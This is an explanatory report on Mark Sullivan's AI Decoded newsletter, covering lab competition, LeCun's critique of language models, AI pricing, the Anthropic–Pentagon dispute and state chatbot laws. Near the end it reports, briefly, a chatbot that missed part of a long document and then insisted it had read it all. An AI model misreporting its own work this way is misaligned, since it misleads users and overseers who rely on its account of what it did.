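# AI Decoded, Mark Sullivan's AI newsletter at Fast Company

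## What AI Decoded is and how it is written

AI Decoded is a weekly newsletter about artificial intelligence from Fast Company, an American business magazine. Mark Sullivan, a technology reporter on the magazine's staff, writes it. Fast Company emails it to subscribers and also publishes issues as articles on its website. According to the greeting at the top of an issue, the newsletter "breaks down the most important news in the world of AI".

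Fast Company writes for people who work in or run businesses, most of whom are not engineers. One of its main franchises is Most Innovative Companies, a list that firms apply to join. Roush (2025), in *Two Fast Company editors among the layoffs*, put the franchise's revenue goal from applications at $2.72 million. Companies that hope for coverage are therefore also a source of the magazine's income, though nothing ties that business to the newsletter.

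Fast Company's *5 AI newsletters to make you sound smart, fast* gives a fair idea of the audience. It recommends one daily digest to people with five minutes "between pouring your coffee and jumping on your first call". It mentions AI Decoded in a parenthesis that the writer blames on an editor, so the mention is an advertisement for the magazine's own newsletter and doesn't show that the newsletter is good. The article also reached readers outside the technology world when LeadingAge Ohio, an association of organisations that care for older people, shared it as *Five AI Newsletters to Make You Sound Smart Quickly* (2025).

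Sullivan came to AI from consumer technology. Roush (2016), in *Fast Company hired VentureBeat's Sullivan*, reported that he would cover the major consumer hardware and software companies for Fast Company. He had spent the previous 21 months covering Apple and health technology at the news site VentureBeat, and before that nearly seven years as a senior editor at PCWorld and TechHive, where he wrote reviews, how-to guides and commentary. *Mark Sullivan*, an undated speaker's biography from The AI Conference, still describes his beat as the products of Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung, although he discussed AI agents on stage there with Michele Catasta, head of AI at the coding company Replit.

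By December 2025 he described the job differently. Sullivan, in *OpenAI must adapt to a world where it's no longer invincible*, introduced himself as a senior writer covering emerging tech, AI and tech policy. (Fast Company has also called him a senior reporter.)

### Launch and present status

It is not clear when AI Decoded began. Searches turned up no launch announcement, no first issue and no sign that it started on LinkedIn. The earliest dated trace is a copy of Fast Company's article feed that a feed reader stored on 9 May 2024. It includes an entry on using AI to find patterns in signal data before an attack, followed by the AI Decoded greeting, in almost the same words the newsletter was still using in 2026, and an invitation to sign up for it "every week". The newsletter was therefore running weekly by May 2024 at the latest, and could be much older.

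Whether Sullivan still writes it in late 2026 is also unconfirmed. The latest issue found is Fast Company's *Don't get too used to 'subsidized' chatbot costs* (2026), from 19 March. The lack of later issues is weak evidence that the newsletter has stopped, because most of the freely available material comes from sites that copy Fast Company's articles, and those sites may have copied fewer of them.

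### The shape of an issue

The December issue follows the usual format. After the greeting, Sullivan introduces himself and lists the contents, which are a lead essay on the pressure facing OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and two items on a change in AI leadership at Apple and the music industry's new cooperation with AI music apps. He then gives a sign-up link and asks readers for comments and ideas. He had already written a separate article about Apple's AI chief that week, so part of the issue revisited his own reporting.

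Sullivan sometimes drops this format. He devoted a whole January issue, *A Q&A with Amanda Askell, the lead author of Anthropic's new 'constitution'*, to one interview about the document in which the AI company Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave.

The lead essay mixes news with opinion, sometimes in the same paragraph. *Anthropic's autonomous weapons stance could prove out of step with modern war* (26 February 2026) starts with two paragraphs of mostly straight reporting on a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In the third, Sullivan adds in brackets that Anthropic's chief executive has "a strong case". He opens the fourth by saying the chief executive is right, but then writes "The trouble is" and forecasts where warfare is heading.

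The sourcing also changes at that turn. The reporting includes named people, a contract value and a deadline. The forecast relies on what "military leaders often say", and Sullivan names no official or document in the paragraphs that introduce it. This is normal for a column, but readers should weigh the two halves differently, because the facts in the first are easy to check against other coverage and the second is Sullivan's reading of a trend.

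Issues published on the web also have two titles, the article's headline and a separate heading over the lead essay, and the two do not always express the same confidence. In the March issue, the one-sentence summary under the headline says that the AI industry "will likely" copy Uber in growing first and raising prices later, while the heading over the essay describes the cost of AI as rising "surely". Quoting the prediction from only one of these lines may make Sullivan sound more or less certain than he was.

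### What Sullivan covered, November 2025 to March 2026

The fullest open list of his work is *Mark Sullivan*, a page on QOSHE, which collects columnists' articles. It has 50 headlines, dated from 12 November 2025 to 19 March 2026. Sorting them by theme gives a rough picture of his beat.

In this count each headline goes into one theme, judged by its wording and by the standfirst where QOSHE prints one. The following rules, applied in order, settle the overlaps:

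1. Anything about the Pentagon or weapons goes under safety and military use.
2. Any other headline about lawmakers, courts or government goes under law and politics, even if it also concerns a safety rule or a chip maker.
3. Headlines about harm, misuse or limits on what a model may do join safety and military use.
4. Headlines about chips, funding, share prices or a possible bubble go under chips and investment.
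5. What remains goes under companies and products if it concerns a particular company, product or type of product, and under "other" if it does not.

| Theme | Headlines | Typical subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and products | 23 | New models, coding agents, Apple's AI strategy, chatbot prices |
| Safety and military use | 8 | The Pentagon dispute, age checks, face-swapping fraud |
| Law and politics | 8 | State AI laws, Nvidia in Washington, immigration enforcement |
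| Chips and investment | 6 | Nvidia's rivals, SoftBank's share sale, funding for a new AI company |
| Other | 5 | Trust, workplace adoption, doubts about human-level AI |

Nearly half the headlines on the list, 23, are about companies and products, and seven of those concern newly released models. This result does not depend much on the sorting rules. Most of the doubtful cases involve Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Two headlines about its lobbying are counted under law and politics, and two about its healthcare work are counted under companies and products. Moving all four to chips and investment would raise that theme from six headlines to ten, but companies and products would still be far ahead with 21.

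Four of the eight safety headlines come from the Pentagon dispute, and all four appeared between 26 February and 11 March. Without that story, safety would account for four headlines in four months. Sullivan was evidently willing to follow a safety story closely once it became a fight between a well-known company and the government. The list contains much less evidence that he regularly covers safety research, although headlines are an imprecise way to detect such coverage.

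Three of the eight headlines on law and politics concern ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Two are about apps that track its agents, and one is about technology executives' comments on its operations in Minnesota. None of the three is mainly about AI, since Sullivan covers the technology industry in general.

Of the 50 headlines, 24 name Anthropic (nine), OpenAI (eight) or Nvidia (seven), and none names more than one of the three. Google and Apple appear in four each. Microsoft and Samsung appear in none, although Sullivan's conference biography lists both as part of his beat.

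All of this describes Sullivan's whole output rather than just the newsletter, because QOSHE lists issues and ordinary articles together without marking which is which. Issues usually seem to come out on Thursdays. Those of 22 January, 26 February and 19 March did, though the December issue is dated a Friday. The period contains 19 Thursdays, so a weekly newsletter could account for at most about 19 of the 50 entries, and the other 30 or so must be ordinary articles. From 8 January on, QOSHE lists at least one Sullivan piece for every Thursday, but it lists two for some Thursdays, so the date alone doesn't identify the issues.

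### Beside Fortune's Eye on AI

Fortune, another American business magazine, has a similar newsletter, Eye on AI, with a more openly commercial purpose. *Can A.I. bring back the three-martini lunch?* (Kahn, 2021) described it as a weekly covering "artificial intelligence and business". Fortune's *Eye on AI* now describes the subject as how AI is "rapidly transforming business", including the Fortune 500, the magazine's ranking of the largest US companies. AI Decoded's greeting mentions only the most important news about AI, not business or any particular reader. The headlines differ too. Of the 14 pieces that Fortune listed between 19 May and 2 July 2026, three have "ROI" (return on investment) in the title, and a fourth is about companies counting the cost of AI. None of Sullivan's 50 headlines uses the term, and the nearest is one arguing that AI's biggest problem is implementation. The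 periods differ, so some of the gap may come from a change in the news. AI Decoded also depends much more on one reporter's interests and judgement than Eye on AI, which now comes out on Tuesdays and Thursdays under several bylines. Two of Eye on AI's writers, Jeremy Kahn and Beatrice Nolan, host a companion video show, according to Fortune's *Beatrice Nolan*.

### What survives in the open

Fast Company keeps many issues behind a paywall. The freely available record consists of reprints, extracts and lists on other sites. It is fairly dense from November 2025 to March 2026 but thin for the 18 months before that, back to the feed entry of May 2024. It can support claims about what Sullivan argued during that one winter, but it is a poor basis for saying how his views changed over the newsletter's life.

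The fragments also differ in how useful they are as evidence. The free copy of the February issue has six paragraphs, which show the start of an argument but not how Sullivan qualified it later. A digest site carries an extract of the January interview, with quotations from Askell and Sullivan alongside the site's own summary, but only the quotations are good evidence of what either of them said. On QOSHE, only the 12 newest entries have a standfirst, and three of those break off mid-sentence. The other 38 entries have only a headline.

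A headline alone is better evidence of an article's topic than of its writer's opinion, partly because editors write the headlines at many magazines. "Gemini 3 may be the moment Google pulls away in the AI arms race" shows that Sullivan covered the November 2025 release of Google's model and that Fast Company thought a Google lead was worth suggesting. Judging how far Sullivan himself believed in that lead requires reading the article.

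## Competition between AI labs and doubts about the technology

### The changing lead among the labs

*Gemini 3 may be the moment Google pulls away*, a regular Fast Company article from 19 November 2025 rather than a newsletter issue, is more cautious than its headline. Sullivan reports that the new model came top on many benchmarks, the standard tests labs use to compare models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro 31.6%. He explains why Google might stay in front. It has worked on machine learning since 2001, and its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. It also has a web index going back to 1998 and the videos on YouTube. But he concludes only that these advantages "may help sustain" Gemini's position.

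TechTalks' *What to know about Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) counted three changes in the lead in coding in seven days, from Google to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and then to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Sullivan covered the latest change in Fast Company's *With new Opus 4.5 model, Anthropic's Claude could remain the best AI*, which put Anthropic "back atop" the coding rankings. Opus 4.5 had scored over 80% on SWE-bench, a test of software engineering, against Gemini's 76.2%. This was apparently another ordinary article rather than a newsletter issue, since it came out on a Tuesday.

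By 12 December, Sullivan thought OpenAI's reply to Google "looks like a winner", as he wrote in *OpenAI is clapping back at Google's Gemini 3 with a new GPT-5.2*, also an ordinary Fast Company article. GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro by 12 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a different software test, but by only half a point on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. Sullivan added that benchmarks need to be combined with real-world use.

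In *Google's Gemini 3 Pro*, the lead item of the 21 November newsletter, Sullivan wrote that the names at the top of the benchmarks seem to change "every six months or so", though he expected people to remember this release. Most of the item consists of other people's verdicts, seven under "Thumbs-up" and three under "Thumbs-down". One critic accused Google of tuning the model to the tests. The favourable group includes even the AI sceptic Gary Marcus, who called Gemini 3 a great model of its kind but said it still hallucinated and was certainly not AGI.

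The issue of 5 December covered OpenAI's finances. Sullivan cited estimates from SimilarWeb, a web analytics company, that ChatGPT's share of traffic had fallen from 87% to 71.3% in a year while Gemini's had risen from 5.7% to more than 15%. OpenAI was heading for a loss of $9 billion to $11 billion in 2025, on revenue of about $13 billion. Following the analyst Ben Thompson, Sullivan described the company as an aggregator, a business that gathers as many users as it can and works out how to make money from them later. Such a business needs constant growth, so no longer having the best chatbot would threaten OpenAI's finances as well as its reputation. He therefore approved of its decision to put shopping and advertising aside and improve ChatGPT. He also warned that things can change quickly in AI. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 six days later.

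This coverage underrated Anthropic as a contender for the overall lead. The December essay mentions Anthropic's new model once, in brackets, as a probable source of pressure on OpenAI. That month, Fortune (2025) reported that Claude had, by some figures, overtaken OpenAI among business customers. Axios' *Anthropic's "infinite vibe coding machine"* (2026) pointed out in January that the race was not just between Google and OpenAI. Sullivan later covered Anthropic much more, including its gain in customers during the Pentagon dispute.

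A year on, Anthropic and OpenAI are ahead of Google on the best-known composite ranking, the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. In July 2026 the top four entries in the company's *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* all belonged to those two labs. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Anthropic's best model 58 points, OpenAI's 57 and Google's 50. Google had narrowed the gap by 17 November, when *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) listed its Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 points, behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at about 62 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in first place.

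So Google did not pull away. Sullivan's picture of a lead that keeps changing hands has been more accurate, although an Anthropic model is first in all three of these snapshots, which could have missed changes in between. First place also depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first despite finding it bad at software engineering.

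### LeCun's case against language models

In the Gemini article, Sullivan also wrote that the first company to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) may dominate the AI market as Google has dominated search. Yann LeCun thinks the labs are pursuing the wrong goal with the wrong technology. LeCun won the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, and was until recently Meta's chief AI scientist. The newsletter led with him on 18 December 2025 and 12 March 2026.

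The newsletter's December issue, which Fast Company's South African edition ran as *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (Sullivan, 2025), sets out LeCun's objection to the idea of general intelligence. LeCun says humans are good at some physical tasks and very good at dealing with one another, but computers beat them at chess and calculators beat them at arithmetic. In his view, humans seem general to themselves only because they cannot imagine the problems they are unable to grasp. Sullivan replies that a creature can be a generalist without being the best at everything, but then writes "I don't know who's right".

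LeCun's technical argument doesn't depend on that dispute. He accepts that language models are useful but thinks they are unlikely to reach human-level intelligence, because words, images and code carry too little information about the physical world. In his view, a system would need much richer data, such as video, and a different architecture to organise it. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a talk in which he described systems that learn from sensory input to build "world models", or internal models of how the world works. With memory and the ability to plan, such a system could try out an action in its model before taking it.

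LeCun is now building this at Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI). The December issue cited a report that he was seeking $585 million. In March, Fast Company's *Investors bet $1 billion on AI pioneer Yann LeCun's vision* (2026) reported that AMI had raised $1.03 billion. The company had about a dozen employees, according to The Decoder's *Investors bet $1 billion on Yann LeCun's vision for AI beyond LLMs*. The Next Web (2026) reported that AMI had no product or revenue and would spend its first year on research, so its approach can't yet be compared with the language models it is meant to surpass.

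Sullivan himself seems only slightly committed to these views. In March he suspected that LeCun would attract the people needed for "a good shot at functioning world models", a prediction about recruitment. Later in the same issue he wrote that generative models were still improving and that the pace "appears to be accelerating".

In early 2024 LeCun told TIME that language models "can't really reason" and can plan only things they have been trained on. Mathematical results from 2026 are strong evidence against this part of his position. By July the Anthropic model Fable had helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem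 about how well computers can approximate hard optimisation tasks. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, considered the proof's construction completely new. Nobody had solved these problems before, so the models could not have copied the answers from their training data.

A defender of LeCun could fairly answer that labs no longer train their models on text prediction alone, and that mathematics is the easiest subject for them because a proof is made of symbols and can be checked. LeCun's claim about the physical world needs a different kind of test, and there is little evidence of that kind. Artificial Analysis scored GPT-6.2 Astra at 79 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 75 on a benchmark of how well language models understand, plan and act in the real world. Those are respectable scores for systems that supposedly lack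 the right foundations, but the benchmark is a research preview and its makers are already adding harder tasks.

LeCun's conclusion about high-value work has held up better than his claim about reasoning. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and published the results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The models relied on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work.

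These are failures of judgement in desk work, and a better grasp of physics seems unlikely to fix them. The study supports LeCun's view that language models still fall short of skilled people, but offers little support for his explanation of why. It covers only one organisation's work, and two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

### Adoption as the bottleneck

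In the 19 February 2026 issue, *AI's biggest problem isn't intelligence. It's implementation*, Sullivan argued that the limits of the models mattered less than how companies used them. The issue starts with two studies that seem to conflict. Researchers at MIT found in 2025 that 95% of large companies had seen no measurable effect on profit and loss, despite spending $30 billion to $40 billion on generative AI. Researchers at Wharton later found that three in four business leaders reported positive returns.

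Sullivan calls the Wharton result somewhat rosier, but both findings can be true. An executive who approved the spending may well see a benefit that never shows up in the accounts.

Sullivan attributes the mixed picture to uneven adoption. Software developers gain clearly from coding agents, and retailers from better customer-service chatbots. Companies with good data, a clear strategy and enthusiastic staff make progress, but he suspects that many older firms are stuck running pilots. Early on, workers also lose time correcting or training the tools. The MIT researchers attributed their result to the years organisations need to adapt, not to the limits of the tools. Sullivan concludes that how quickly large organisations fit AI into everyday work "ultimately matters" more than how smart the models become.

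The next item in the same issue undercuts the headline with evidence that agents' limited intelligence was still a large part of the problem in early 2026. It describes the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark built from the kinds of projects companies give to remote contractors, such as game development and video animation. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, completed 3.5% of them. Patient managers and tidy workflows would not have enabled it to complete the rest. Sullivan grants that the result may temper the most bullish claims about agents, but he doesn't connect it to the essay above it.

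Later figures suggest that getting people to use AI was the easier part. Oxford e-Research Centre (2026) cites an OpenAI study in which the number of individuals outside software development who used agents each week rose 137-fold between August 2025 and early June 2026. The starting number was probably small, and OpenAI was measuring its own success, but the increase doesn't suggest that people were reluctant to use agents.

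The ride-hailing company Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in about four months, an overspend covered in Fortune's *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget* (2026). According to Kotaku, the company had not foreseen how many employees would use the AI tools or how much they would cost. An Uber executive said the expense becomes "harder to justify" without a direct link to useful features for customers.

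This is close to Sullivan's argument, except that Uber's staff adopted the tools quickly and the company lacked a way to show their benefits. National statistics don't show a productivity boom either. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of the range of the past two years. That figure is equally consistent with slow implementation and with models that cannot yet do enough of the work, as Epoch AI found.

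McKinsey agrees with Sullivan that the next constraints are likely to involve applications, skills and workflows, though as a consultancy it sells help with all three.

### Will chatbot prices rise as Uber's did?

Sullivan used Uber as a warning about what AI would cost months before the company's AI bill became news. In the newsletter's 19 March issue, he argued that chatbot prices were artificially low. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was profitable, and investors were covering their losses. Those investors would eventually want returns, he wrote, so prices "will almost certainly go up".

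Sullivan cites Uber as a precedent. The company used venture capital to keep fares low and pay drivers bonuses while it built its network, then raised fares by 50% to 80% between roughly 2018 and 2022, depending on the study. Some of the same venture capital firms now back the AI labs. Sullivan also worries that people will hand over more of their thinking to chatbots, much as they came to rely on apps for transport and groceries.

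So far, though, the price of any given level of performance has fallen. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a 750-fold drop. Some of the newest models also cost less than earlier ones. Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra 20% below its predecessor, and that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matched that predecessor's overall score at about 15% of the cost per task.

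Falling prices don't prove that the labs cover their costs, since those prices may still be subsidised. But they do show a weakness in the comparison with Uber. A taxi ride takes about as much of a driver's time as it did ten years ago, so Uber had little choice but to charge more once the subsidy ended. A lab whose costs fall fast enough could end its subsidy without raising prices.

Customers' bills can rise all the same, because a bill depends on three quantities:

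> total bill = number of tasks × tokens per task × price per token

Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text. Fortune (2026) cited a brief by the consultancy Bain, which found that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while token use grew by 450%. Total spending therefore rose to 2.75 times its earlier level, with 5.5 times as many tokens used at half the price. Cheaper tokens encourage companies to run more agents and automate more work, and an agent can use many tokens on one task.

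Buyers also tend to move up to better models. Epoch AI's estimate holds performance constant, but a company that always wants the best model keeps paying for the newest one. GPT-6.2 Astra costs four times as much per token as GPT-6.2 Sol. Kan and colleagues wrote that Claude Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks.

If Sullivan meant total spending on AI, companies such as Uber support his forecast, though their spending rose because they used AI more, not because a subsidy ended. If he meant the price of a given quality of answer, he has been wrong so far. The competition he covered all winter also makes his forecast less likely. People may come to depend on AI without depending on any one supplier, so a lab that raises its prices risks losing customers to others with similar models.

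It is still early to judge, because the investor pressure he described may only now be starting. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing. Uber raised its fares sharply years after it had offered cheap rides, around the time of its own listing in 2019.

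## AI risk, military use and regulation

### The Pentagon dispute and the argument from speed

The 26 February 2026 issue of AI Decoded covered a dispute over a $200 million contract between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The contract barred the use of Claude models to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted the models available for "all lawful purposes". He gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to agree. Hegseth threatened that if Amodei refused, he would use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence, to obtain the models without guardrails. He also threatened to declare the models a supply chain risk, which would steer every government supplier away from them.

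Sullivan correctly wrote that Hegseth was insisting on this "after the fact", but Anthropic was not the only target. According to the think tank AEI, a Pentagon memo required "any lawful use" language in all its AI services contracts within 180 days, which reopened the deal with Anthropic.

Sullivan agrees with Amodei that, for now, the military relies on human judgement to avoid violating people's constitutional rights, and that if AI makes the decisions, no human is there to object. He calls the company's stand "laudable". But he has doubts about the future of the "kill chain", the series of communications and decisions that leads to the destruction of a target. The human in the loop is often a government lawyer who decides questions about the rules of engagement. Cyberwarfare, hypersonic missiles and drone swarms leave less time for those decisions and may eventually leave none. The US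 military may then have to take people out of the loop to keep up with its adversaries. The free copy of the issue ends there.

Time pressure varies a lot between weapons, though. A ship under attack from a drone swarm may have seconds, but a commander planning a strike on a building usually has longer, and a lawyer can still review that target even if the enemy has hypersonic missiles. The argument is strong for defence against incoming fire, much weaker for choosing whom to attack, and irrelevant to the surveillance of Americans.

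Amodei accepts much of it anyway. In his public statement on the dispute, he wrote that even fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". He objected that today's models are not reliable enough to power them and that the guardrails they need don't exist yet. He said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer to work with it on reliability. Anthropic's limit on weapons was therefore a judgement about current technology, and widespread use of autonomous weapons in the future would not prove it wrong.

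Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) gave an example of speed conflicting with reliability, in which an AI weapon can destroy a dangerous drone swarm almost instantly but has a small chance of firing on a civilian flight. One of Axios' sources asked whether even a one-in-a-million chance of unpredictable behaviour would be too high. That depends partly on how many decisions the weapon makes. Over 100,000 independent decisions, a one-in-a-million risk each time gives a nearly 10% chance of at least one failure. A navy might still accept that risk if the alternative were losing ships.

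The Pentagon holds that the military, not Silicon Valley executives, should make such judgements. Amodei agrees that military decisions belong to the department and says it is free to choose another contractor, but he refuses to supply the product for these two uses.

More reliable models would not satisfy critics whose objections are legal. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) objects that autonomous weapons would have difficulty telling civilians from combatants, which is partly a matter of reliability. But it also objects that the systems are so opaque that it would be hard to hold any operator or developer responsible for what they do. *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*, by Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues on the international law blog Opinio Juris, connects Anthropic's limits to three duties in the laws of war.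 Even against a fast enemy, armed forces must distinguish civilians from military targets, avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain, and take precautions to spare civilians.

Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates others. If it bound every side, it would reduce the pressure to match rivals, which is the premise of Sullivan's argument. But such a treaty is a long way off. Dorsey and colleagues write that after nearly a decade on the question, states still disagree about definitions and whether they need binding rules. Sullivan's forecast therefore looks reasonable.

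His suggestion that competition may *force* the change is more doubtful. Human Rights Watch says a Pentagon memo from January apparently dropped the requirement that operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If so, the Pentagon relaxed the rule as general policy, not because a particular threat left no time for review.

A "human in the loop" may also have less control than the phrase suggests, because software can choose which targets that person sees, even if they approve every strike. Dorsey and colleagues call Anthropic's limits "quite minimal", partly because they may allow AI targeting systems that stop short of full autonomy. The limits also presumably allow mass surveillance of people outside the United States. Anthropic released a new version of its general safety policy on 24 February, two days before Sullivan praised the company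 for standing up for its values. Dorsey and colleagues considered the new version weaker and vaguer than the old one.

### OpenAI's deal and the lawsuit

Anthropic did not give way. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, as Fortune (2026) reported, and Hegseth directed his department to designate the company a supply chain risk. AEI says no American company had received that label before.

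In his next article on the dispute, on 3 March, Sullivan (2026) reported that Anthropic had benefited commercially, as Claude reached first place on the app stores and its downloads and paid subscriptions surged.

Two days later the newsletter covered Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Fast Company's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal once again calls Sam Altman's credibility into question* (2026) points out that Altman spoke up for Anthropic on the Friday of the deadline, although he had reportedly begun talking to the Pentagon about a replacement contract that Wednesday. Sullivan writes that OpenAI announced its deal the day after the deadline, but Fortune (2026) and Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says Pentagon Deal Looked 'Sloppy'* (2026) date the announcement to the Friday, which makes the sequence look slightly worse for Altman. He conceded that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

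Altman said the contract guaranteed that the Pentagon wouldn't use OpenAI's models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Sullivan found it odd that OpenAI's lawyers could get this in days when Anthropic's had failed over weeks, and he concluded that OpenAI had probably accepted language that promised these things "in a completely non-binding way". But he quotes no clause of the contract. His evidence is the timing and a reported remark by Amodei, a competitor, that OpenAI's negotiations amounted to "safety theater". According to Fortune, OpenAI said it had achieved the same restrictions in a different way.

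Sullivan's suspicion has some support. Human Rights Watch says OpenAI agreed to "any lawful use". If that term governs the contract, even a fully binding promise about surveillance may rule out only what the law already forbids.

On 2 March Altman said the Pentagon would add explicit language against domestic surveillance, based on existing US law. Sullivan's article closes by asking whether Anthropic hadn't objected to surveillance that existing law already permits. Anthropic had made that objection, and Amodei's statement gives the example of the government buying detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, which AI could combine into a picture of anyone's life. But Bloomberg reported that the additions would also stop intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency from relying on OpenAI's services.

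By 11 March, Anthropic had sued the Pentagon, and Sullivan was reporting that leading researchers and major technology companies were backing the company. Minevich (2026) argued in a Fortune commentary, *Anthropic just sued the Pentagon*, that the blacklisting may weaken America's most advanced AI company just when the country needs it. Competition with adversaries, on which Sullivan based his February forecast, is therefore also an argument against the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. The open list of Sullivan's articles contains nothing on how the courts handled the case.

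### Claude's constitution

Anthropic also limits its models through training, a method Sullivan covered in the issue of 22 January, a month before the dispute. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) described the new constitution as a bet that models that reason about values, and don't just follow guardrails, will behave well in situations nobody anticipated.

Sullivan's *A Q&A with Amanda Askell* quotes Askell on how Anthropic trains Claude on its constitution. Claude writes much of the training material. It invents situations in which the constitution might be relevant and thinks through what the constitution would recommend, and Anthropic then trains the model on the results. Some of the material only teaches Claude what the constitution contains. The digest site Briefly, which carries the extract, describes a further stage in its own summary. The model judges which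 candidate answers comply with the constitution, and reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred behaviour, makes such answers more likely.

According to this description, the model writes the lessons and grades the answers. If it misread the constitution, the same mistake could affect both, unless people checked the results. Askell's quoted answer doesn't mention such checks. Briefly prints none of Sullivan's questions, so we can't tell from the extract whether he asked about checks or what else he left out.

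*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that it plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. This agrees with Askell's account, but it is the company's description of its own method, not a test of how well the method works. Sullivan's introduction calls Askell the document's main author, but the document credits two lead authors, Askell and Joe Carlsmith, and lists "several Claude models" among the other contributors.

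Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models, so it could not replace the terms of a military contract.

### State laws and who pays for bad advice

Most American AI legislation has come from the states, which passed 145 of the 1,208 AI bills introduced in 2025, according to The Next Web's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026). The Trump administration wants federal preemption, which would override many of these laws. Sullivan covered this effort on 26 November 2025 in "Inside the Trump administration's dicey play to block states from regulating AI".

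On 11 December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. Michigan Public (2025) warned that the order might not be legal. Suing is also slow, since the government has to win in court before a state law is struck down. Congress could act faster, but by April 2026 it had twice rejected proposals to preempt state AI laws, once by a Senate vote of 99 to 1.

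Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House and its allies in Congress tried again in June with a package that a spokesperson said was not "blanket pre-emption" of all laws on AI or child safety. A separate bipartisan bill would preempt state AI laws for three years and, in exchange, require certain developers to address risks before releasing their models. Axios thought that bill was unlikely to advance in this Congress.

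New York's Senate Bill S7263 is an example of the kind of state law at stake. Fast Company's *New York lawmakers want AI chatbots to stop pretending to be doctors* (2026), an ordinary article from 6 March, explains that the bill would ban chatbots from giving the advice that licensed professionals normally give in 15 fields, from medicine and law to land surveying. People who believed the advice had harmed them could sue the chatbot's operator, and labelling the chatbot as AI would not protect the operator. A Senate committee had just approved the bill by six votes to none.

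Sullivan sees the bill as part of a growing shift among lawmakers from transparency to liability. The other laws he lists don't support this very well, and New York looks more like an exception. California's law leaves enforcement to state healthcare boards and gives users no right to sue. The laws in Nevada, Illinois and Utah restrict AI in mental healthcare, and he mentions no right to sue under any of them.

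The bill may also go further than most legislators will accept. In April the law firm Dechert called its future uncertain and pointed to Virginia, where a similar proposal with a right to sue never got out of committee. Dechert also warned that companies could be liable even without a new law. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission made DoNotPay stop advertising that its AI service worked like a human lawyer.

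The most important detail for business readers may be which company would have to pay. Bloomberg's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* argues that the bill exempts developers who license their models to others. A clinic that built a chatbot on a licensed model could be sued, but the lab that trained the model would not be. Sullivan writes only that users could sue the operator, and many Fast Company readers work for firms that would be operators.

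The Bloomberg article proposes a narrower law against false claims, such as a chatbot's claim to hold a professional licence. That would be easier to enforce, but it would do little for someone who knows the adviser is a machine and follows its bad advice anyway. Sullivan cites a 2025 study in which 22% of people aged 18 to 21 used chatbots for mental health advice, and presumably most of those users knew they were talking to a machine.

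### Trust as a benchmark

Fast Company's *AI's most important benchmark in 2026?*, an ordinary article that Sullivan published on 2 January, treats unreliable answers as a problem for the AI industry as well as for users. His benchmark is trust, specifically "competence trust", the belief that an AI tool is accurate and doesn't make up facts. He says users build this trust gradually, starting with simple tasks and trying harder ones if the tool does well. If it does badly, they think twice about automating the next task.

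Sullivan's trust in chatbots both grew and diminished during 2025. One chatbot missed something in a long document, then insisted that it had read the whole document. Another produced a report supposedly based on 20 sources but didn't link any statement to a source. After it added citations, Sullivan found two places where a key fact depended on a single source he didn't much trust.

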